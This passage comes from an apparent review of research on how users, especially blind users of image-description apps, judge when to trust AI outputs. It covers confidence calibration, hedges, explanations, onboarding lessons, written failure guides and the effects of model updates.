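With enough practice, people may learn how reliable a particular tool's confidence figures are. Li and Steyvers tested this by distorting the figures shown to some of their 200 participants. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%, and then decided whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time. Participants found out immediately after each round whether they had judged the AI correctly, and they earned a cent for each correct judgement.

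| Confidence pattern | Typical figure when the AI was right | Typical figure when it was wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for both overconfidence and underconfidence. Early on, they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People had much more trouble with the reversed pattern. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

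The researchers modelled the learning with a simple equation:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI shows, and v is the person's estimate, based on c, of the chance that the AI is right. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. After each round, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to how surprising the result was.

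At the start, people treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, the average values of b and w imply that people took a displayed 60% to mean about 70% at first and about 30% by the end. Even 30% was too high, because answers displayed at 60% were almost always wrong. In the reversed group, the people who failed to learn ended with w near zero, so they were ignoring the displayed confidence rather than inverting it.

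A phone user has far less opportunity to learn. Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues made about two entries a day. At that rate, a user who found out whether the tool was right for one answer in ten would need about eight months to get the feedback that the experiment's participants got in nine minutes. She would also mostly learn about errors that had visible consequences. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing.

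Their AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. The distributions they used imply an AUROC of about 0.998, far above that of the stated confidence in Ferdous's tests. People can learn with practice that "90%" really means 70%, but practice can't make up for confidence scores that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How much calibration matters to users

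In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a model's probabilities are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Groups of 30 or 35 people saw different versions of the probabilities.

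Calibration cut the average error in the rain probabilities from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, and in the loan probabilities from 6.4 to 0.6. It made no clear difference to people's trust or to how closely their actions followed the predictions.

The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One common formula for the perceived probability is

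w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, a displayed 90% feels like 79% and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. To correct for this, the software displays about 90% when the real chance is 79%. In both experiments, people followed the adjusted figures more closely in their actions than the calibrated ones, but did not report trusting the model more.

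This method is doubtful for a perception tool. Nizri and colleagues did not show that people made better decisions, and people can follow a model more closely without deciding better. Someone who took the displayed 90% literally would expect an error rate of 10% when it was actually 21%. If her break-even error rate were 15%, she would skip a check she needed.

A much larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy does affect people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice, which was right for ten puzzles. The label matched the advice's accuracy in eight puzzles (high confidence when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed in seven,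 and was medium in five.

Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched whether it was right, but by only 2 when it didn't. The main problem was right advice labelled as low confidence. People who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when they saw that label, but usually switched when the right advice was labelled as high confidence. A high-confidence label on wrong advice also made people more likely to give up a right answer, although more people kept their answer than switched.

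The two sets of results are compatible. Calibration changed the rain and loan probabilities modestly, and the skin cancer percentages by only about 8 points on average. Few people would act differently on hearing 82% instead of 90%. Fregosi and colleagues call their matching labels "calibrated", but the labels did more than match an average. People could also use them to see which answers were right, so the experiment is really evidence for the value of error detection. A developer who has to choose should probably work on separating right answers from wrong ones before correcting a figure by a few points.

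### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which one person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. Participants said whether they would accept each of the AI's moves or step in. Most could read the AI's message but couldn't see which piece it had placed, which put them in a position similar to a blind user's. Only about 36% of the moves were correct.

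About 42 people saw each version of the messages. The last column applies the d′ formula to the average acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.0 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |
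| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.9 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often just repeated the instruction, so its message was the same whether the move was right or wrong. A precise description let people compare the piece the AI had placed with the piece the person had asked for. This helped them catch some of the errors without rejecting more correct moves.

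Adding expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones helped people about as much as seeing the board. But the researchers could do this only because they knew which moves were wrong. For a realistic version, they added the same words whenever the model's estimates were spread widely enough over the available pieces. 69% of these expressions of doubt fell on wrong moves. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, adding them at random would have done nearly as well.

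People accepted correct moves 49% of the time when a badly placed hedge appeared on them, compared with 87% for the same moves without it. The AI sounded equally unsure in both hedged versions, so asking users how confident it seemed would not have revealed which version was useful. The study found no measurable benefit from realistic hedges, but it doesn't prove that they did harm, because the difference between them and plain descriptions was not statistically reliable. Participants only reported what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the game.

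### When an explanation helps

Unlike a percentage, an explanation can give people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found both effects in three experiments, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

The first study had only 27 participants, who had to choose the panel that completed a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

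In the second experiment, 100 people in groups of 20 solved similar puzzles with an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who read explanations from a language model corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 38%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups also got their answers from different models.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often answers would have been right if software had taken the AI's answer when its top option was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation was done afterwards on the same people's answers, so the rule needs a separate test. Still, the result suggests that a tool may sometimes do better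 to abstain when its score is low than to show the score and leave the decision to the user.

The third experiment used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and explanations worked much better. Among 80 people, again in groups of 20, those who read the language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. People with explanations accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 48% of its errors, both higher rates than in any other group.

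The difference probably arises because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, while it is harder to match a written explanation to a visual pattern. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations also helped when people could easily check them. A blind user can't compare an explanation with the photo at all. If her app identifies a box as the 200 mg strength "because the label shows a 2 before the zeros", she can't check that reason but may feel more sure of the answer.

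Showing where the uncertainty lies may be more useful to someone who can inspect the image themselves. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's label and an uncertainty score. The AI was wrong on six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed most to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the AI was right and to fall when it was wrong and had a high uncertainty score. When it was wrong but had a low score, the effect was mixed. The result is promising but preliminary, because the study had only five experts and no comparison group.

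Experts can also trust explanations for poor reasons. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete alongside AI teammates, which gave answers with explanations and confidence figures. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But features such as the presence of quotations also swayed players, even though other features better predicted whether the AI was right.

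The quiz also showed why it is risky to compare confidence figures from different systems. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When players and AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. A user with two image-description apps has no more reason to believe the one that reports higher confidence.

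### Wording, numbers and sound

For a tool that speaks its answers, stating the chance of error rather than the chance of being right is the best-supported choice, although the direct evidence with blind users comes from a single experiment. "There's a 20% chance this is wrong" takes about as long to hear as "I'm 80% sure", and it reminds users that they may need to check.

The choice between numbers and words is less clear. MacLeod and colleagues found no difference. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people disagree about what percentages mean. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence while another treated it as medium. But "fairly sure" is at least as vague. Frequencies helped in the skin cancer experiment, but the version with two numbers would be hard to follow by ear. "I get about 8 in 10 photos like this right" is simpler, but none of these studies tested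 it.

The right choice also depends on the stakes. "Fairly sure" is probably enough for soup, but even "99% sure" is not enough for the tablets. Numbers are most useful for decisions between these, such as the cooking time with a break-even rate of 5.6%, where checking is worthwhile at 90% confidence but not at 98%.

A single confidence figure for a long answer can hide which claims are doubtful. If an answer contains ten separate facts, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about a 90% chance that the whole answer is right. An answer with nine certain facts and one at 90% has the same overall figure, but the user could resolve the doubt by checking that one fact. Attaching doubt to the particular claim would therefore help, as in "This is the 200 mg box, but I'm not sure of the first digit." The results from Poelitz and colleagues suggest that the developer should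 first test whether the claims the tool flags as doubtful are really the ones that are wrong, because users will take the flags seriously either way.

Spoken warnings take time, and users can come to ignore them. In MacLeod's interviews, one participant dismissed "I think it's a tree but I'm not sure" with "okay, whatever", and another called the confidence levels the least useful information. A short tone on the doubtful word would be quicker, but it can't indicate whether the problem is glare, blur or a missing corner. Some users already struggle with the beeps Seeing AI uses to help them aim the camera, so another sound could confuse them. None of these experiments compared spoken warnings with other sounds. A design worth testing would mark the doubtful word with a tone, then give a spoken reason and a suggestion for the next photo if the user asks.

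## Teaching users where a tool fails

Even if a tool doesn't reliably flag its own errors, users may learn which situations produce them. How well they learn depends on the person as well as the pattern of errors, since people pick up some patterns quickly and others hardly at all.

### Errors that people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an online game set on a factory line. In each round, the player saw an object, such as a small blue circle, and an AI called Marvin gave a verdict on whether it was defective. Accepting the verdict earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The player could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so players couldn't learn to recognise defective objects and could earn money only by learning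 when Marvin made mistakes. With these payments, accepting a verdict is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

Marvin was wrong about every small circle, but one player learned this only gradually. After an expensive mistake on a small red circle, the player began overriding Marvin on those but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. After several more losses, the player overrode Marvin on the blue ones too, then wrongly accepted one more verdict on a red one before treating all small circles alike. The player's early rule covered only small red circles, so it missed Marvin's errors on blue ones. An overly broad rule, such as one covering all small objects, leads to needless checks.

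Players earned more when one rule covered all of Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Consistency mattered too. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to half. The rule was still worth following, but accepting a verdict on an object outside it earned only 1 cent on average. Players who accepted these verdicts lost 16 cents about one time in seven, which must have made the rule hard to believe.

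Perception tools are more like this last version, and their patterns are usually weaker. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on about three out of four of the faulty VizWiz photos, so a user who checked its answers on such photos would usually find them correct. The players also learned the result of every round, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players. A blind user who seldom finds out whether an answer was right is unlikely to work out such a rule alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the errors might help people cope with more complicated patterns. They did not test this, but it is a reason to write failure conditions down.

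### Thirteen blind users and a headset

*Investigating the Intelligibility of a Computer Vision System for Blind Users* (Ahmed, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing such teaching with blind people. Thirteen people aged 17 to 33, all registered blind, tried a Microsoft Research headset that finds people nearby and announces the names of those it has stored. Several participants could still see objects some metres away.

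Everyone learned what the sounds meant. One knock meant the headset had detected a person, and a different knock meant it had detected a face. A woodblock sound rose in pitch as the camera lined up with a face, and a snap meant it had found the face. The six people in the basic group learned only this.

The other seven, the enhanced group, also learned how the headset worked. It could detect a person up to 10 metres away but was best at identifying faces within 4 metres. It covered an angle of 160 degrees, roughly from shoulder to shoulder. A head or torso had to be visible for it to detect someone, and the eyes, ears and nose for it to name them. It treated a person's position as unchanged for 10 seconds, so it could announce someone who had already moved away. The researchers also explained why the headset might give a knock without a name. The person might be too far away, have their face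 turned or covered, or not be stored in the system, or the wearer might be moving their head too fast.

Each participant then entered a room staged as a careers event and looked for a recruiter, who sat silently in the far corner. Two people were chatting in the middle of the room and a third was demonstrating technology. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how they would teach someone else to use the headset. They added a point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each mistake.

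| | Basic group (6 people) | Enhanced group (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the sounds | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge of how the headset works | 0.83 | 4.57 |
| Knowledge of what to do | −0.17 | 2.00 |
| People who scanned from side to side | 2 | 5 |
| People who scanned up and down | 1 | 4 |
| People who explored by walking around | 5 | 1 |
| Average time to find the recruiter | 1 min 13 s | 2 min 31 s |
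| Average workload rating (0 to 100) | 23.5 | 23.1 |

The enhanced group's higher score on how the headset works was expected, since the researchers had just told them. Their score on what to do is more interesting because Ahmed and colleagues count none of the instructions as advice on how to act, so the group seem to have worked that out from the facts. One man heard nothing when he looked around the room, so he looked down and then bent until his head was at sitting height, and the headset detected the recruiter.

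People in the basic group sometimes filled the gaps with guesses. One thought the headset could name a person from a foot, an arm or some hair. Another said that a beginner trying to identify someone should start by facing away from that person.

Scanning helps the headset because it widens the area the cameras cover, making it more likely to announce a name. But the enhanced group took longer on average to find the recruiter, though chance could easily explain the difference, and the task felt no easier to them. With 13 people, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on speed. The task may also have been too easy for better knowledge to help, since almost everyone found the recruiter within a few minutes.

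Ahmed and colleagues did not test which of the facts mattered or whether people remembered them later. Still, their results support telling users what a tool needs in view, as well as what its outputs mean. A comparable fact for a phone app is that one photo can't show all of a curved label. A user who knows this can work out that she should turn the bottle.

### An algorithm that finds bad habits

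The makers of the headset knew its range and angle, but nobody may know in advance where a large model fails, or where people trust it too much or too little. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds these cases and turns them into lessons for onboarding, a short course people take before using a tool to learn when to rely on it.

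The software starts with a set of examples, such as road photos, with known correct answers. For each one, it needs the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and a record of whether people relied on the AI when they had it. It can then compare what people did with what would have worked better.

Next, a model called CLIP converts each photo into a long list of numbers. Similar photos get similar numbers, so the software can treat them as points that lie close together. It searches for a region of neighbouring points where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habit. The gain from a region is

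G = Σ (loss from people's present habit − loss from the recommended choice)

added up over all the photos in it. Suppose a region contains 50 photos, and people ignore the AI on most of them and get 20 wrong. If relying on the AI would give only 8 errors, the gain is 12. The software also requires a region to be neither too small nor too large, and most of its photos to call for the same choice. After finding one region, it assumes that people will follow the new rule there and looks for the next.

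Users can't interpret a region of points, so a language model describes it for them. The model first reads captions of 15 photos from inside the region and 5 from outside. Its first description of one region was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". The software then found the outside photo that best fitted this description and the inside photo that fitted it worst, and gave both to the model as corrections. The outside photo showed a busy city street at night. After two rounds, the description included the missing detail that the highway was uncongested. In the group's previous study, people had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so correctly.

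The course begins with a card that gives the AI's average accuracy, people's average accuracy and the AI's accuracy on a few kinds of photo. In the road test, for example, the AI was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. In the lesson for each region, the learner first answers a question about one photo, with the AI's answer shown, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule for the region, see how well people and the AI do there, and look through more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

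Mozannar and colleagues tested the course by asking people whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light. Each group had 50 people, who judged 20 photos per condition. Everyone who used the AI saw the card, including those who had no lessons.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
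| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| People with AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| People with AI, no lessons, with live recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% | 6.8 |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and no other version clearly beat having no lessons. But the experiment doesn't show that the written rules caused the gain. The simpler lessons used regions from another method and gave people practice and feedback without descriptions. People who took them scored only 2.2 points lower than those who took the full lessons, a difference that chance could explain.

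The live recommendations were advice on whether to use the AI's answer, shown during the task whenever a photo fell in one of the regions. People who had taken the lessons pressed the button to adopt the AI's answer on 67% of photos when they saw recommendations and on 26% when they didn't. Although they followed the advice, their accuracy did not improve.

The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. People scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People given only live recommendations scored lower, at 69.8%, and took about six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons the lessons didn't help: GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations often included statements that it could not answer the question,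 so people already had a warning not to rely on it.

The road test is the best evidence here that teaching can improve people's decisions about pictures, but the course would need some changes for blind users. They can't look through a gallery of examples, so they would have to practise with real objects in their hands. The course also assumes that people who ignore the AI can use their own eyes. A blind user would need another photo or some other check instead.

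### Plain statements of how often the AI fails

A developer who knows some of a tool's weaknesses can tell users about them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested messages such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and naming birds. In each task, some worked alone, some had an AI, and some had an AI with the messages.

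Each person judged 30 items, for which the researchers had scripted the AI's answers. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five from one difficult group and one of five from another. The messages appeared with the ten difficult items.

People with both the AI and the messages were more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. The AI without messages did not clearly improve overall accuracy in any task. However, the overall difference between having the AI with messages and having it without them wasn't statistically clear either, which weakens the evidence that the messages themselves helped.

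The strongest result involved two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who had the AI without a message did worse on these than people who had no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who had the AI with the message did about as well as those who had no AI.

The messages about reviews identified two kinds that the AI tended to get wrong, very short reviews and those with many exclamation marks. But people could tell real reviews from fake ones only 56% of the time on their own, so knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them on those reviews. Their overall accuracy rose mainly because they relied on the AI more for the other reviews. On satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without help and caught the AI's errors unprompted.

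A warning about a failure is therefore most useful to someone who would otherwise miss it and has a better source of information. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or serious, keeping each description short enough to remember, and including what to do about the failure. For a blind user, "the app often confuses tins of the same shape" meets only part of this standard, because it doesn't explain how to distinguish the tins.

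Live messages may have worked better here than in Mozannar's road test because the failures were concentrated in the items that came with a message, where the scripted AI was wrong 60% or 80% of the time. Few real tools fail that often on a type of input that a developer could describe in a sentence.

The messages did not change how much people said they trusted the AI in any of the three tasks. A developer who tested the messages only with a trust questionnaire would have missed their effect.

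### First impressions and memorable errors

What people learn about a tool also depends on which errors they see first. For *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave students an AI tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions, objects and places. The students used it to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Of the 110 students whose results counted, some started with the rules the tool handled well and others with the rules it handled badly.

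Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The order did not clearly affect how well students judged the tool's weaknesses.

Explanations of the tool's results didn't correct either impression. When the researchers later asked students to predict whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search, the students were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was about the same whether or not they had seen explanations, but those who had seen them were more confident in their predictions.

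Nourani and colleagues suggest that a training course should start by showing mostly the tool's strengths, with an occasional error, and concentrate its explanations on the errors. They didn't test this mixed order, but it seems a sensible compromise for a blind beginner, who could stop checking after a week of correct answers or give up on a useful app after an afternoon of errors.

Late errors can also leave a strong impression. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were protecting children on social media. In most groups the AI raised one false alarm, either minor or serious, at the start, at the end or in between.

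Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Only the military setting produced clear differences between particular conditions. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that had seen no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically clear.

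One error in 14 outputs is the same evidence about the error rate whether it comes first or last, unless the tool has changed in between. A serious error is a good reason to check similar outputs more often, because the loss from another would be large, but not to start checking everything. A user who records how many outputs she checked and how many were wrong is less likely to base her decision on the latest error alone. The record also helps protect her from being misled by a demonstration that ends with a run of successes, one way Freel and colleagues fear designers could manipulate trust.

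### When the tool changes

An update can make what users know about a tool's errors wrong, even if it makes the tool more accurate overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with the Marvin game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some players, the update only removed errors, while for others it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had always judged correctly.

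Players did better after an update that only removed errors. But players whose update introduced new errors did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to unlearn one rule and find another.

The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

C = outputs that both versions get right / outputs that the old version got right

Suppose a tool's accuracy on 100 photos rises from 80% to 85% after an update, and C is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the new version gets the same 80 photos right and five more, C is 1. If all 15 of its errors are on photos the old version got right, only 65 of the original 80 are still right and C is 0.81. Both updates raise accuracy by the same amount, but the second adds 15 errors where the user has learned from experience not to look for them.

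Ordinary retraining does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues retrained models that predicted reoffending, loan default or death in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Every model became more accurate, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can improve the score by penalizing errors during training on examples that the old version got right. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, this caused little loss of accuracy up to a point.

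Users may not notice an update. For *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people used face recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with a randomly selected Microsoft model from either 2017 or 2021. After each search, they said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

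This is striking because the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one returned 20. But the portrait usually changed from one search to the next, so people may have attributed the difference to the photo. A phone user has the same difficulty because she rarely photographs exactly the same thing twice.

On its own, the new model recalled 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. People gained less, identifying 63% of the matches in the new model's results and 56% of those in the old model's, and they picked wrong faces about as often with either.

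Users who knew that a model had been updated, but not how, formed conflicting theories about what had changed. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War portraits could switch between the old and new models for two weeks, knowing which was which. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Some thought the new model was better at matching facial features, while another user preferred the old one because it seemed to consider beards, chins and hairstyles. One suspected that the new model could read writing on the photos, and one found it faster, although both models took the same time. Mohanty and colleagues point out that developers often can't practically test a model on every specialised use, which is one reason why updates come with so little explanation.

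### Writing a failure guide

A failure guide is a short written or recorded list of the conditions in which a particular tool fails and what to do about each. The procedure below combines the findings above with the break-even rule, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The developer is best placed to write the guide, but an organisation for blind people could also do it, as could one user working with a sighted helper for an afternoon.

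The first step is to choose the tasks. The guide needs an entry only where a failure condition would change what the user does. Sorting tins needs few entries, and reading tablet strengths needs one, which is to check every time. Conditions matter most for tasks in between, such as reading a cooking time, where the user might check a crumpled packet but not a flat one.

Next, the writer collects evidence. The list of conditions that make photos hard to read is a good starting point, but the guide should describe how this tool performs on this phone. The helper photographs 20 household items twice each, once in good conditions and once with a single thing changed, such as the lamp turned off. For each photo, they ask the app the question the user would ask and compare its answer with the item.

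If the true error rate in the dark is 25%, 20 photos will almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of seeing no errors is only 0.3%. But 20 correct answers show only that the error rate is probably below about 15%. The break-even error rate for the cooking time is 5.6%, so it would take about 54 correct answers in a row to show that checking it isn't worthwhile. If five items each fail in only one lighting condition, and lighting makes no difference, the chance that all five fail in the dark is 1 in 32.

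Each entry then states a condition, a sign, a consequence and an action. The sign must be something the user can notice. "Glare on the label" is useless to someone who can't see it, whereas "a shiny packet under the kitchen light" is something she can feel and remember. The entry for the two boxes of tablets might look like this, with an invented test result:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
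| Condition | Two medicine boxes that differ only in strength |
| Sign | The boxes feel the same, and you are asking the app for a number |
| Consequence | The app may read out the wrong strength in a normal-sounding sentence, and you could take the wrong dose |
| Action | Don't take a tablet on the app's answer alone. Ask the pharmacist to read each new box, and put a rubber band round the 200 mg one |
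| Last tested | 1 December 2026: wrong on 3 of 20 boxes |

The action matters more than the figure because once the pharmacist has read the box and the rubber band is on, the woman no longer needs the app to tell the two boxes apart. If the warning were only "The app may have difficulty with complex packaging, so use caution," she wouldn't know what to feel for or what to do.

A rule with one or two features is easier to learn than one with several exceptions. "Check any number on a round bottle" is better than a list of the bottle sizes and fonts on which the tool failed, even if it causes a few unnecessary checks. None of these studies establishes how many entries people can remember. Mozannar's courses had at most ten lessons, and five entries is probably enough to start with.

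### Teaching and testing the guide

The user should practise with real objects instead of only hearing the list. As in Mozannar's course, she first takes a photo, hears the answer and decides whether to act on it or check. Then the helper tells her whether the answer was right and reads out the entry that applies. The session can start with mostly things the app does well and a few it gets wrong, and finish by repeating the items she misjudged. The helper can then read out the totals, which are more useful for her to remember than the last error.

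The guide should be tested on items the helper has not practised on. Asking her to recite the entries isn't enough, since Ahmed's enhanced group knew far more about the headset but didn't find the recruiter sooner. The test could use ten right answers and ten wrong ones that she has saved from the app, each with the object to hold. Suppose she accepts nine of the right answers and eight of the wrong ones before the lesson. Her sensitivity, d′, is about 0.4. If she accepts eight right answers and three wrong ones afterwards, it is about 1.4, and she has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. If she accepts only five right answers and three wrong ones, it is about 0.5, and the guide has mainly made her more suspicious. With so few items, only a large change in d′ is meaningful.

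The helper should repeat the test a week or two later, because the experiments by Ahmed, Mozannar and Cabrera each tested people in a single session and don't show how long such lessons last. An entry the user has forgotten may be too complicated, or it may cover a situation so rare that a rubber band or a label would help her more than a rule.

### Keeping the guide up to date

Users can't be expected to notice an update, so the guide needs a regular test. If the app accepts saved photos, the helper can keep 30 that the app answered questions about correctly, along with the questions and right answers, and run them again every month and after any announced update. Because the files are the same, a different answer comes from the tool and not from the camera or the light. Some models' answers vary from one run to the next, so any photo that gives a new error is worth testing again.

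The compatibility score for that set is the share of the 30 photos that the app still gets right after the update. If an update has introduced errors on 10% of such photos, the chance of seeing at least one of those errors in the set is about 96%. A new error in a condition where the user has learned to trust the app deserves an immediate warning, even if the app has improved overall. The helper can then take more photos in that condition and write a new entry if they confirm the problem.

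Photos that used to fail are worth keeping too. If the app now reads them correctly, the helper can test that condition again with 20 fresh photos and perhaps delete the entry, so the user can skip checks she no longer needs. The entry for the tablets should stay, because 20 correct readings are far too few when a misreading could do serious harm.

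## Ways to check an output and how many errors they catch

Many entries in a failure guide will include an instruction to check the answer, and how much that helps depends on the check. The 90% catch rate in the break-even examples was an assumption. Some common checks catch far fewer errors, and a few can make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is.

The table lists the checks in order of effort. The times are rough estimates for someone who uses these apps often.

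| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Time | Who else sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with context | Absurd answers, garbled words | Plausible errors, such as 100 for 200 | Seconds | Nobody |
| Touch, sound or smell | The wrong shape, weight, material or contents | Print, colour, differences between look-alikes | Seconds | Nobody |
| New photo with one condition changed | Errors due to glare, blur or framing | Errors the model makes on good photos too | Under a minute | The same company, which receives another photo |
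| Follow-up question | Missing details, confusion about which object the user means | Misreadings that the model repeats | Under a minute | The same company |
| Second model | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both make | A minute or two | Usually a second company |
| Sighted person | Most visible errors | The person's own slips, anything out of view on a video call | Seconds to hours | The person, who may also see the room |

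### Fit with context

An answer that makes no sense in its setting is probably wrong, and experienced users notice this almost automatically. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people, all of whom used Seeing AI. One knew that "dot corn" at the end of a web address should be "dot com", because "rn" looks like "m". Another dismissed Be My AI's description of a familiar bar because it listed brands the bar didn't sell.

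The same interviews show how context can mislead. Seeing AI gave one participant a paperwork deadline of October 1st. The date was written as 10/01 and meant January 10th, but the spoken sentence sounded normal. Another participant doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in a school staff room because they had worked in several schools and never come across one there, but a colleague confirmed that it existed. A surprising answer is therefore a good reason to check further rather than assume the tool is wrong.

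Context also works best for people who already know the subject well. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI, one of whom caught a wrong measurement because they knew the field. Dey and colleagues point out that people have the least to compare an answer with when they most need to judge it.

### Touch, and a test with fifteen products

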